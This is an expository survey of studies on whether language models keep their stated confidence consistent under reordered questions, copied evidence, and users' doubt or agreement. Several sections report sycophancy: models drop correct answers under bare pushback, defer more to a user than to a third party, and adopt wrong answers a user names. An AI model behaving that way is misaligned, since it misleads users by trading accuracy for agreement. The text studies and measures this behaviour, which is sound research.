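The models learned the same fact about the surgery in both conditions, so this isn't a failure of order invariance for evidence. The conditions differed in whether the models' own estimates were already in the conversation. In at least 99% of sessions, the models said that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. If that is right, whoever performed the surgery must be the doctor, and the answer should be 100%. The median answer of 95% therefore conflicts with the models' own later estimate. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found a similar benefit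 from having earlier answers in the conversation. When researchers asked for related probabilities in separate conversations, more than half of the judgments left the model open to bets that were certain to lose money, but stronger models were mostly coherent within a single dialogue.

Answering another question first can prompt further thought about the same facts, so a tester can require only that the model's stated probability not shift on average. Claude failed even this requirement, because its final probability was consistently higher when the estimates came first.

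## Repeating one piece of evidence

Reordering keeps the number of items in a conversation the same. A tester can also add an item that the model has already seen. Suppose the guidebook writer reports that a friend remembers 1893 from a plaque beside the canal, and a second message then gives 1893 as well. What the second message is worth depends on where it came from:

- If the writer pasted the first message twice by accident, it is an exact copy.
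- If she retold the friend's report in new words and left the original in place, it is a paraphrased copy.
- If another visitor read the same plaque, it is a second report from the same source.
- If someone found the date in an archive that has no connection with the plaque, it is an independent report.

### What three reports are worth

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculate how much repeated and independent reports should raise confidence in a yes-or-no claim, such as that a canal opened before 1900, when each report is right 65% of the time. Starting from even odds, one report in favor has a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.35, or 1.86, so it raises confidence from 50% to 65%. A copy always agrees with the original, whether the claim is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and seeing the same report three times still gives 65%. Three independent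 reports in favor multiply the odds by 1.86³, or 6.4, which raises confidence to 86%.

Reports from one source fall in between. Suppose that the plaque is right with probability a, and that each visitor, independently of the others, reports the opposite of what it says with probability e. A visitor's report is right if the plaque is right and the visitor reads it correctly, or if both are wrong:

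r = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With a = 0.749 and e = 0.199, r is 0.65. If the claim is true, all three visitors support it with probability a(1 − e)³ + (1 − a)e³, or 0.387. If it is false, they all support it with probability (1 − a)(1 − e)³ + ae³, or 0.135. The likelihood ratio is 2.87, so confidence should rise to 74%.

Shao and colleagues measure dependence as the correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source, which is 0.3 in this example. If the plaque is less reliable (a = 0.688) and the visitors are more careful (e = 0.101), each report is still right 65% of the time, but the dependence is 0.6.

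| Three agreeing reports | Worth, in independent reports | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one report | 1 | 65% |
| One source, dependence 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| One source, dependence 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| Independent | 3 | 86% |

Extra visitors help because they make a misreading less likely, but they can't reveal that the plaque is wrong. At a dependence of 0.3, no number of visitors can raise confidence above 74.9%, the chance that the plaque is right. The first three visitors bring it to 74.1%.

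A tester is therefore justified in requiring confidence to stay the same only when the repeated evidence is known to be a copy. If the tester doesn't know how much a second visitor's report depends on the first, the test can still require confidence to lie between its level after a copy and its level after an independent report. The copy should also look accidental, since a user who repeats a claim on purpose may be insisting on it.

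### When nobody says which reports are copies

Readers often can't tell a copy from an independent report. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, prove that no rule can always recover the sources from the text alone if different arrangements of sources can produce the same text. This can happen in ordinary conversation, since an independent report may use exactly the same words as a copy.

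A rational reader has to average over the possibilities that the second message is a copy and that it is independent. Suppose the two are equally likely, and people copy right and wrong reports equally often. If the claim is true, the second message supports it with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.65, or 0.825. If the claim is false, the probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.35, or 0.675. The ratio is 1.22, so confidence should rise from 65% to 69%. A second report known to be independent would raise it to 78%.

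The wording can help the reader decide. Suppose both messages contain the same long sentence, which two independent writers would both choose only one time in ten. The probabilities become 0.5325 and 0.5175, and confidence should rise only to 66%. Two answers of "yes" give no such clue, because most people would use that word.

A small rise in confidence after an unlabeled copy is therefore not an error. In this example, a rational reader's confidence rises by four points, within the tolerance of five, but a reader who thought copying was less common would raise their confidence further and fail the test. To test invariance, the tester should state explicitly that the second message is a copy.

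### Copies with a labeled origin

Shao and colleagues gave models all the information needed to calculate the correct probability exactly. In each of 2,976 artificial cases, two sources issue three reports each about a hidden yes-or-no fact. The prompt states the starting probability, how reliable and how dependent the reports are, and which source each one comes from. The models replied with a number, so this experiment does measure stated confidence.

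On a low reasoning setting, Claude Opus 5.5 came within a tenth of a percentage point of the correct figure in all but two cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all but one. In a separate test with 240 cases, the researchers replaced one report with a new report, an exact copy or a paraphrase. In the prompt, they identified the original of each copy or paraphrase and explained that such lines add nothing new. Both models responded to the new report exactly as much as they should have. Their responses to the copy and the paraphrase differed by at most 0.0006, on a scale where one independent report counts as 1.

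Weaker models did much worse with the same information. When the three reports from a source were certain to agree, Claude Haiku 5.5, with reasoning switched off, gave them the weight of 2.9 independent reports instead of one. GPT-6 Luna, also without reasoning, repeated the starting probability in just over half of its answers.

This is strong evidence that the best current models can do the calculation, but it doesn't show that they would notice copying on their own. In a follow-up, the researchers made the task somewhat more realistic by describing the dependence in words instead of giving exact figures. Opus then gave three agreeing reports a weight of 1.86, when the correct weight was 1.70. In the plaque example, that would mean a confidence of 76% instead of 74%.

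### Telling a model to count each source once

Developers sometimes try to prevent double counting by instructing the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested a version of this instruction, which was to use only the earliest report from each source. Opus and Sol followed it in every case, and their answers got worse whenever the reports from a source were not fully dependent on one another.

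Counting one report per source lost the most accuracy when the three reports shared a source but their errors were independent, as when the plaque is certain to be right but each visitor might misread it. The mean squared distance from the correct probability rose from almost zero to 0.044, a typical error of 21 percentage points. For example, if all six reports support a claim that started at even odds, the correct confidence is 98%, but counting one report per source gives 78%.

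The same instruction could help Haiku, which counted dependent reports too heavily. Haiku's squared error fell from 0.031 to 0.001 when the reports were fully dependent, but rose from 0.014 to 0.043 when their errors were independent. A milder note that warned against both overcounting and undercounting did almost no harm to any of the four models, but it also helped little, reducing Haiku's error on fully dependent reports by only 0.003.

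Part of the problem comes from choosing the earliest report. If three visitors split two to one, their evidence is equivalent to one report for the majority's answer, but the earliest visitor may be the one who disagrees. Shao and colleagues calculate that counting each source's majority once would reduce the error from 0.045 to 0.019 when the reports' errors are independent, though they didn't test models with that instruction.

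### Three reprints of one story

Copies had a much larger effect in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026). Four models used short reports from invented news outlets to judge claims about invented people, so they could not have known anything about these people beforehand. The table shows how often each model answered "True" to 80 false claims.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, one outlet | Three wordings | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
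|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 0% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 62% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 61% | 100% | 0% |

These figures measure how often a model accepts a claim, not its stated confidence. If a model accepts every claim to which it assigns a probability above 50%, and most of its estimates are just below that, a rise of a few points could produce the jump from 6% to 71%. Allowing the answer "Unsure" considerably changed the result after one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro then accepted only 11% of the claims and answered "Unsure" for the rest. Three copies of the report still raised acceptance to 59%, so the forced choice doesn't explain the whole effect.

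The models also accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. They had no way to tell true claims from false ones, so the results concern how models count reports, not how well they detect lies.

In the plain three-copy condition, the reports came from different outlets and weren't labelled as copies, so some rise was reasonable. The note is a better test of invariance because it identified all the reports as reprints of one wire story. It made no significant difference to Llama 3.2 or phi4. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected. It accepted 64% of the claims after a single report but none with the note, and it also rejected true claims. A known copy should leave confidence unchanged. Metales and colleagues suggest that the model treats the note as a warning and doesn't use it to count sources. When "Unsure" was available, Gemini chose it for every claim with the note.

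In one variation, attributing the same text to Reuters, AP and BBC News lowered acceptance to 55% for phi4 and 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This fits the calculation about wording, since three rival newsrooms are unlikely to write the same sentence independently. Llama 3.2 and phi4 also accepted fewer claims with ten copies and no note (44% and 50%) than with three copies.

Three differences can explain why Opus and Sol handled copies so well while these models didn't. First, these models may be less capable, since Llama 3.2 and phi4 are small and the Gemini models date from 2025. Capability matters even when the prompt discloses everything, as the results for Haiku and Luna show. Second, the tasks differed. Shao and colleagues supplied a complete statistical model and asked for a probability, while Metales and colleagues asked for a verdict on a news item of unknown reliability. Third, Shao and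 colleagues labeled every copy. Neither study varied these factors separately. A tester could do so by giving Opus or Sol the news reports, with and without the note, and asking for a number.

Liu and colleagues summarize a study by Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), which found that repeating a claim could reverse 13 open-weight models' preference for more credible sources. This finding, too, concerns which claim a model adopts, not how confident it says it is.

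### Repetition, speakers and records

When a new outlet copies a report, it adds both a repetition and a speaker. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, separated the two in 300 scenarios where sources disagree about a fact. They first repeated a report, then had a second speaker pass on the same report, and finally gave the second speaker a separate original record, such as another photograph or log. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each step changed the share of choices for one of the two answers.

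| Model | Repetition | Another speaker | Separate record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +2.7 | +1.3 | +75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.0 | +5.7 | +58.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | +6.7 | +35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +17.3 | +9.7 | +27.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | +42.3 |

The first two steps, repeating a report and adding a speaker, add no evidence, so they should not change stated confidence. They had almost no effect on GPT-5.4. For Claude Opus 4.7, the two together had as much effect as a separate record. Yet it answered 97% of direct questions about the reports' origin and quality correctly, so it had not simply misunderstood where they came from. GPT-6 Sol's confidence fell 23 points when a report was repeated, which violates invariance just as a rise would.

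The effect of a separate record also depends on what other information the model has. In another set of scenarios, where the sources' past accuracy also varied, GPT-6 Sol's choices depended almost entirely on past accuracy, and separate records changed them by only 0.7 points. A tester comparing a copy with an independent report should therefore keep the sources' past accuracy equal. These results measure choices, and a model's stated confidence could respond differently.

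Even the way software divides text into records can change how strongly a model favors an answer. Liu and colleagues gave four small open-weight models 160 words from one source, either as one record or as four, and measured the relative likelihood of two prepared answers. Splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 points. Merging four separate sources into one record lowered the probability by 9 to 32 points, although the words and their order stayed the same.

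Some of this effect came from the extra headers and separators around the additional records. When the researchers gave both versions six slots and the same total length, the effects shrank to between 0.6 and 13.3 points. They stayed positive in all 16 comparisons, but a second set of texts about fictional products gave mixed results. Splitting one marketing brief into four records raised the probability by 27 points for Phi-4-mini and lowered it by 4 for Mistral-7B. A tester who adds a copy as a new record should include a control with the same number of records, to avoid mistaking a formatting effect for double counting.

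### Does repetition affect truth or every rating?

People tend to rate repeated claims as truer than new ones, which is called the illusory truth effect. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) traces it to an experiment by Hasher and colleagues (1977). Students rated 60 statements in three sessions two weeks apart, and gave higher ratings to the repeated statements whether they were true or false. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. But familiarity can also make people like something more or think it more important (the mere exposure effect), and truth ratings alone can't distinguish the two effects.

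Bouleimen and colleagues therefore asked four small models to rate statements for truth, importance, sentiment and interest, each from 1 to 7. A model first played a social media user reading five feeds of four posts, with one statement appearing in every feed. It then rated that statement and three new ones. Across 100 statements, the researchers found a different pattern for each model:

- Gemma 3 4B showed an effect they describe as specific to truth.
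- Qwen2.5-7B gave repeated statements higher ratings in general.
- Llama 3.1 8B rated them slightly truer but lower on other qualities.
- GPT-5-nano rated them no truer and was mildly skeptical of them.

The increase was less clearly specific for Gemma, because its other ratings rose too in the simpler of the two analyses. The models could also comment on or share the posts before rating them, so a higher rating may partly reflect a model's own earlier reply.

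If a model's stated confidence in a statement rises after it sees a labeled copy of the evidence, a tester can ask the model, in separate branches of the conversation, how interesting or important the statement is. If those ratings also rise, the model may be responding to familiarity rather than counting the copy as evidence.

A model can also appear to handle copies correctly because it discounts every later message. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that successive messages together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. This discount reduces double counting of copies but also makes a model underrate independent reports. To detect this, the tester needs another branch that includes an independent report.

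### Removing copies before the model reads them

If a model counts copies as evidence, a developer can remove the copies from its input. This would often matter in news, where Metales and colleagues linked 18.9% of 200,000 sampled articles to a near-copy from another outlet. In a simulated stream of reports, they grouped the copies they detected and showed the model only the earliest report from each group. This lowered acceptance of copied false claims by 10 to 24 points in all four models, while acceptance of true claims fell by at most 4.2 points on average.

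Finding the copies is the difficult part. A detector that compares overlapping phrases caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that language models had reworded. A second detector therefore checks the names, numbers, dates and quotations in a later report, and treats the report as a copy if less than 40% of them are new. It caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 independent reports. But it caught only 17% of articles in which journalists had reworked the same source, probably because journalists usually add details of their own.

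One missed copy can make a single source look like two. If the detector misses each of ten rewrites with probability 0.09, and the misses are independent, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or 61%. In practice the misses clustered, and the detector missed at least one copy in only 3 of 20 groups of ten rewrites. When the researchers inserted claims into real articles and ran both detectors, acceptance of reworded false claims fell from 67% to 14% for phi4 and from 62% to 9% for Llama 3.2. Llama 3.2's acceptance of true claims also fell by 10 percentage points, because repetition had been persuading it of those as well.

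Filtering, like the instruction to count each source once, discards whatever a second report from the same source adds. Liu and colleagues propose a method that preserves more of that information by removing only exact duplicates within a group and combining the passages that differ into one record. With their natural texts, keeping the extra passages raised the probability of the supported answer by 3 to 30 points over using one passage. The method still depends on knowing which reports belong in the same group.

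### Training on reports with a known lineage

Another approach is to train the model to take into account where reports come from. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, in effect turned metamorphic relations into a training objective. They wrote sets of artificial conversations in which each message either introduced an observation or passed on an earlier one, with explicit links between them. Training penalized the model if its log-odds changed after a message that only passed something on, or if a new observation had the wrong effect after a string of such messages.

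The comparison versions of Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini were trained on correct probabilities without these extra penalties. After eight relayed messages, their log-odds had drifted by an average of 1.01 and 1.11. The versions trained with the penalties drifted by 0.09 and 0.12. Starting from 50%, an upward drift of 1.01 would raise the probability to 73%, and a drift of 0.09 would raise it to 52%.

A model could achieve this by ignoring all later messages, so Huang and colleagues also compared pairs of messages with the same author and the same stated result, one marked as a relay and the other as a new observation. The comparison models showed 3% and 7% of the difference they should have shown, while the models trained with the penalties showed 78% and 77%. The penalty-trained models also had less error in their responses to new evidence, by 41% and 44% in the main test.

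The researchers read these probabilities from the model's scores for the words "YES" and "NO", so the improvement may not carry over fully to a number the model writes. The training also teaches a model to use a lineage provided in the conversation, not to discover one. A developer could use a copy detector to supply the links, but any copy it missed would be marked as a new observation.

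## Doubt, agreement and insistence from the user

A user can respond to an answer without supplying any facts, for example by asking "Are you sure?" People may ask this more often when an answer is wrong, so researchers disagree about whether a model's confidence should stay the same afterward.

Suppose the model is 70% confident that the answer is 1893 when the guidebook writer asks whether it is sure. If users ask this equally often after right and wrong answers, the likelihood ratio is 1 and confidence should stay at 70%. If they ask twice as often after wrong answers, the ratio is 1/2. This lowers the odds from 7:3 to 7:6, so confidence should fall to 54%.

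In the second case, not asking is also evidence. If users ask after 20% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, moving on without asking has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.6 in favor of the answer being right, which should raise confidence to 76%. The 54% and the 76%, weighted by how often each happens, average to 70%.

Agreement works the same way as doubt. If users say "Yes, that's right" after half of right answers and a quarter of wrong ones, hearing it should raise a model's confidence from 70% to 82%. If a user agrees with every answer, their agreement provides no evidence, and the model's confidence should stay at 70%.

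It is harder to estimate how much evidence a user's insistence carries. Suppose a user has questioned the answer 1893, the model has repeated it with 54% confidence, and she objects again. A pasted copy of her first message would add no evidence, but a real second objection can, because people with only a vague doubt often drop it when the model repeats its answer. If users object again after 40% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, confidence should fall further, to 44%.

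### Two views of bare doubt

On one view, a model should ignore doubt that comes without a reason. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) defines a pressure message as one that asserts disagreement without new information, and counts it as a failure when a model then abandons a right answer. This approach goes back at least to the FlipFlop experiment of Laban and colleagues (2023), who challenged ten models with questions such as "Are you sure?" The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and accuracy fell. Those models are long out of date, but many later tests follow the same design.

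The other view is that a user's opinion is some evidence, so a model can be wrong only in how much it responds to that opinion. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) take this position in *BASIL*, as do Shapira and colleagues. Both groups study sycophancy, the tendency of a model to go along with a user's beliefs or preferences more than it should. Shapira and colleagues tested the common explanation that sycophancy is a bid for approval by telling models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's mistaken belief shifted the answers by similar amounts in both conditions. This is evidence against the idea that models seek approval only when the user will see the answer, but training could still have left a habit of agreement that persists when the user won't.

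The second view is right in principle, since Bayes' rule applies even to messages that give no reason. In practice, testers can't use it to calculate how much stated confidence should change, because that depends on how often real users doubt right and wrong answers, which experiments with scripted users can't measure.

The two views differ more about confidence than about answers. At 54%, 1893 is still more probable than all the other years combined, so the model has no reason to switch. Suppose it started with 70% on 1893, 20% on 1892 and 10% on the remaining years. 1892 would become the better answer only if users expressed doubt more than 3.5 times as often after a wrong answer as after a right one. A message can therefore justify lowering the model's confidence without justifying a change of answer.

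### A third party as the control

Atwell and colleagues tried to separate a model's response to an opinion as evidence from its deference to the user. They asked models for the probability of an outcome, such as how a negotiation would end or whether people in a given country would find an action acceptable. The model first gave the probability from the case alone. In a second condition, the prompt added that a person with a common first name believed the outcome would occur, and in a third, the user expressed that belief. If both opinions are equally good evidence, any additional shift in the third condition is excessive.

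These figures are shifts in log-odds, so they can be added to the log-odds of a starting confidence. The last column shows where the total shift would move a confidence of 70%, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | No opinion to third party | Third party to user | No opinion to user | 70% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | +0.62 | +0.55 | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | +0.26 | +0.35 | +0.64 | 82% |
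| GPT-4o mini | +0.32 | +0.08 | +0.40 | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.08 | +0.07 | +0.15 | 73% |

Llama 3.2 3B shifted only when the user held the opinion, while most of GPT-4o mini's shift occurred no matter who held it. Comparing only the first and last conditions would have made the two models look similarly sycophantic.

The control works only if the user and the third party are equally reliable. Nothing in the prompt suggests that the named stranger knows anything about the case, but the user may know more than the prompt contains, so giving the user some extra weight could be reasonable. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the additional shift would move a confidence of 70% by less than two points.

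A second measure in the study checks the model's stated probabilities against Bayes' rule. The model estimates the prior probability of the outcome and the probability of the evidence with and without that outcome, and the researchers use these estimates to calculate what its answer should have been. They found that a user's opinion increased the error when the model had already moved too far, and usually reduced it when the model hadn't moved far enough.

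The first half of that result is true by construction. The analysis covers cases where the model's estimate was already above the calculated figure and the user's opinion pushed it higher, so the error had to grow. The calculated figure also doesn't count the user's opinion as evidence, so under this measure any response to the opinion can only add to or correct some other error. That is closer to the first view of doubt than to the one the authors defend.

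Atwell and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on the subset of its own estimates that were most consistent with Bayes' rule. Before training, the model's estimates shifted by 1.16 when the user gave an opinion and by about zero when a third party did. After training, they shifted by 0.78 for the user and 0.66 for a third party. The training therefore cut the additional shift for the user from 1.16 to 0.12, but mostly by making the model defer more to third parties.

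### What the user does and which answer the user supplies

"I think that's wrong" only expresses doubt, while "I think that's wrong, it was 1892" also supplies an answer. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated the effect of the user's agreement or doubt from the effect of naming an answer. In each conversation, the model first answered a short factual question and stated its confidence. The user then asked for the answer again, agreed with it or challenged it, and in some versions also named the correct answer or a plausible wrong one.

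The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on the same 200 trivia questions. The model initially answered 119 correctly and 81 incorrectly.

| Second message | Change in stated confidence | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again, warning against needless changes | −0.10 | 0 | 5 |
| "Again, briefly" | −0.01 | 4 | 12 |
| Agrees and asks again | −0.10 | 2 | 8 |
| Repeats the answer and calls it correct | −0.06 | 0 | 2 |
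| Challenges, names no answer | −0.16 | 12 | 71 |
| Names the correct answer | −0.08 | 57 | 10 |
| Challenges and names the correct answer | −0.15 | 65 | 15 |
| Names a wrong answer | −0.14 | 1 | 77 |
| Challenges and names a wrong answer | −0.17 | 0 | 30 |

The bare challenge turned 60% of the right answers wrong and only 15% of the wrong answers right. Tran likens this to added randomness, which fits because the message didn't suggest an answer. When the message named the correct answer, the model corrected 57 errors without a challenge and 65 with one. Naming a wrong answer did more harm without the challenge, perhaps because the accusation made the model more likely to keep its original answer, though the templates also differed in other ways.

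Stated confidence fell after every message, including agreement. If these messages covered everything a user might do, no pattern of user behavior could justify this, because confidence that should fall whatever the user does should have been lower to begin with. The model also answered the question again each time, so in rows with many changed answers, the second confidence figure is often for a different answer. This is less of a problem for agreement, where only ten of the 200 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

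Stated confidence fell by 0.10 after one request to answer again and by 0.01 after the other. Both requests added one turn, which suggests that the number of turns does not explain the fall, contrary to Tran's account. In the request with the larger effect, the user told the model not to change its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong, which raises the possibility of a mistake. The agreeing message may also have been ambiguous, since people rarely ask for an answer again when they have just called it correct.

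The size of the fall is easier to judge if we know the starting confidence. In a closely related set of runs, Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence averaged 28%, although 59% of its answers were right. If we treat that average as the model's confidence in a single answer, a fall to 18% would be appropriate for users who ask again almost twice as often after wrong answers as after right ones.

The effects of these messages differed between models, so they don't support a general rule about doubt. Stated confidence fell on average after all four main kinds of message in each of the six Qwen2.5-7B datasets. This pattern appeared in no other model family. Phi-4's confidence rose after all four, and the 3-billion and 14-billion versions of Qwen2.5 became slightly more confident after agreement. Llama 3 gave so many confidence figures of zero that Tran didn't trust them.

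The finding about supplied answers holds much more widely. In every full-size comparison that Tran retained, challenges that named the correct answer corrected at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern with 27 everyday paraphrases: messages that named the correct answer turned 27.5% of all answers from wrong to right, compared with 2.6% for messages that named no answer.

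Of 81 errors that survived one request to answer again, further requests up to the tenth turn repaired three, and a fresh chat repaired none. When the user offered the option to abstain, the model abstained on 94% of these errors, but also on 62% of the answers it had consistently got right. Naming the correct answer repaired 75% to 95% of the errors, depending on the wording. Tran preregistered two replications of this part of the study, with four models in all. With the planned scoring method, no message without an answer reached the 15% repair rate he had set as the threshold for a meaningful effect.

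The rest of the study is exploratory. Tran had originally predicted that stated confidence would rise under persuasion, and it fell by 0.17.

### Four signals from one conversation

Tran also measured P(True) and two other signals on the same Qwen2.5-7B conversations. The first, sequence likelihood, is the average probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. The second comes from a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal state as input. Tran trained the probe to predict whether first-turn answers were right, then used it unchanged on the second turn.

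| Second message | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Challenges and names a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Challenges and names the correct answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

When the user agreed with the model, its stated confidence fell, the likelihood of its answer rose, and P(True) stayed about the same. A tester would therefore draw a different conclusion about the effect of agreement from each measure. Likelihood can rise because a model is more likely to repeat an answer that is already in the conversation. P(True) changed mainly when the user named a wrong answer, and it fell by 0.85 among answers that switched from right to wrong.

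The probe's reading rose on answers that stayed wrong as well as on those that became right. Tran concludes that it follows the answer the model keeps, not the truth. When he tested the probe on questions it hadn't seen in training, that conclusion held for Qwen2.5-7B, had some support from Llama 3 8B, and failed for the other four models. The disagreement among signals is the more robust result, because it also appeared in other models, although the exact pattern differed.

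### Praise, criticism and the model's own answer

Users also express attitudes that concern the model more than the answer. In one experiment, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* tested short remarks placed before the question. Critical remarks called the model's last answer full of mistakes, approving ones called it perfect, and irrelevant ones mentioned things like a conversation with a toaster. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions from eight tasks and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

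| Remark before the question | Average confidence | Correlation with answer-token probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Approval | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant | 8.65 | 0.18 |

Criticism raised the models' stated confidence, although news of past mistakes should, if anything, lower it. But irrelevant remarks raised it by about the same amount, so the models may have responded to the extra text rather than the criticism. Compared with the irrelevant remarks, criticism made almost no difference and approval added 0.16, or 1.6 points on a percentage scale. Without that control, a tester would have reported that criticism makes a model more confident. The models answered after reading the remarks, so some of the change in confidence may reflect different answers.

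A model's confidence in its answer also depends on whether it can see that answer when it reconsiders. Kumaran and colleagues (2025) tested this with models including Gemma 3 and GPT-4o. Each model answered a question, then received advice and reconsidered, with its first answer either shown or hidden. When the models could see their first answer, they became more confident in it and changed it less often. They also gave opposing advice too much weight compared with supporting advice. Together, these tendencies can make the same model look stubborn in one test and easily swayed in another, so a tester has to show the earlier answer in every branch or in none.

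### Calibration after a persuasive message

If a user's message makes a model's answers less accurate, the model's confidence should fall too. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* tests this with ECE@T, the expected calibration error of the answers given at turn T. A model answered a question, and a scripted user then tried to persuade it to change its answer. For stated confidence, calibration error rose from the first turn to the second in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. With Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, it rose from 22 to 42 points.

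A rise in ECE@T doesn't establish that the persuasive message changed stated confidence. If a model reports 80% for every answer while its accuracy drops from 60% to 40%, ECE@T rises from 20 to 40 points. The fault would be that confidence didn't fall with accuracy. ECE@T therefore measures something different from a test that holds the answer fixed, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

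The result also depends on details of the set-up. For Qwen2.5-7B on trivia questions, the calibration error of stated confidence rose from 44 to 58 points in this study but fell from 50 to 38 in Tran's. The two studies used different persuasive messages. Tran also found that the lower error wasn't a real improvement, because average confidence was about 30 points below accuracy at both turns.

The paper's proposed remedy, MTCal, is a small neural network that estimates confidence from the model's internal state. For each turn, the researchers group the answers by likelihood and train the network to predict the share of right answers in each group. MTCal's second-turn calibration error was between 2 and 9 points across the nine combinations. A version that pooled the turns when calculating its training targets did worse. On Llama 3.1 8B's trivia answers, its second-turn error was 21 points,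 compared with 2 for MTCal.

MTCal does not change the confidence figure that the model gives when a user asks for it in the chat. It also requires access to the model's internals and a set of answers already marked right or wrong. Its training conversations come from a user who challenges every first answer. If real users object mostly to wrong answers, an objection from them is stronger evidence of a mistake than the same objection in training, and the network would need retraining on conversations with real users.

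### Training that also blocks evidence

Developers could make confidence steadier by training models to resist pushback. Ma and colleagues tested what else such training changes. They used four small open-weight models and scored two behaviors:

- Unsupported yielding is the share of initially right answers that the model abandons under pressure.
- Rational updating is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects after seeing a reference note with supporting evidence.

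Before any extra training, Llama 3.1 8B yielded to misleading pressure in 70.5% of cases and updated its answer when corrected in 60.7%, averaged over four datasets. The researchers then trained it on pairs of responses in which the preferred one kept a right answer under pressure. After this training, yielding fell by 33 points on a dataset of factual claims, but updating fell by 54.

This trade-off doesn't always occur. On questions about obscure people and things, the same training reduced Llama 3.1 8B's yielding by 42 points and increased its updating by 10. Training on both goals together also helped, but it failed to improve both behaviors in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset.

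The pressure message in this study proposed a specific wrong answer and then asked whether the model was sure, so it didn't test doubt alone. Given Tran's results, the proposed answer may have caused much of the effect. All the reference notes supported the correct answer, so a model that accepted any note would have scored perfectly on updating.

More recent models show the same association. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the figures were 27% and 98%. Half of these suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 rejected some correct ones. When the researchers told models to resist users' suggestions, the models also followed credible sources less, and the two reductions were closely correlated. Opus 5 holding its first answers more firmly may therefore not be the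 only reason for the association.

The researchers found a possible cause inside two smaller models. When they set 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy to zero, the models also became less responsive to reliable sources, while their general abilities stayed nearly the same. About a third of those weights turned up again when the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources. All of these results concern answers, and stated confidence could behave differently. The results are still a good reason to distrust an invariance score reported alone.

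### The same objection with and without a reason

A better test sends the same objection in two branches of a conversation, once without a reason and once with one, and scores both responses. Suppose the model has answered 1893. In one branch, the user says only that she doesn't think 1893 is right. In the other, she adds that a museum displays an opening-day ticket dated 1894. The tester then asks in each branch how likely 1893 is, even if the model would now prefer another year.

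The test also needs a branch in which the objection comes with an irrelevant fact, such as the length of the canal, because a model may respond to text that merely looks like support. In Tran's experiments with retrieved text, four models kept only 30% to 78% of their previously correct answers when he gave them a retrieved sentence that didn't contain the answer.

Here are hypothetical figures for three models' confidence in 1893:

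| Branch | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remark about coffee | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Bare objection | 70% | 40% | 64% |
| Objection with an irrelevant fact | 70% | 38% | 63% |
| Objection with the ticket | 68% | 36% | 35% |

The effect of doubt, measured as the difference between the bare objection and the coffee, is 0 points for Model A, −30 for Model B and −6 for Model C. The effect of the reason, measured as the difference between the ticket and the irrelevant fact, is −2, −2 and −28 points respectively. Model A ignores evidence, Model B lowers its confidence after any objection, and Model C responds mainly to the ticket. Model A would rank first if the test used only the bare objection. Comparing only the ticket with the coffee would make Models B and C look almost the same, at −34 and −35 points.

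Unlike Ma and colleagues' two rates, these scores don't require the tester to know which answers are right. The tester can build the same four branches for agreement, with a reason that supports the answer.

When the user gives the reason, the test requires a directional change in confidence, such as a fall of at least five points. The requirement for bare doubt depends on whether the tester thinks doubt carries any evidence. If the tester thinks it carries none, confidence must stay within five points of the coffee branch, and Model C narrowly fails. Model C passes if the tester thinks doubt carries a little evidence, because the test then requires only that confidence not rise and that any fall be smaller than the one with the ticket.

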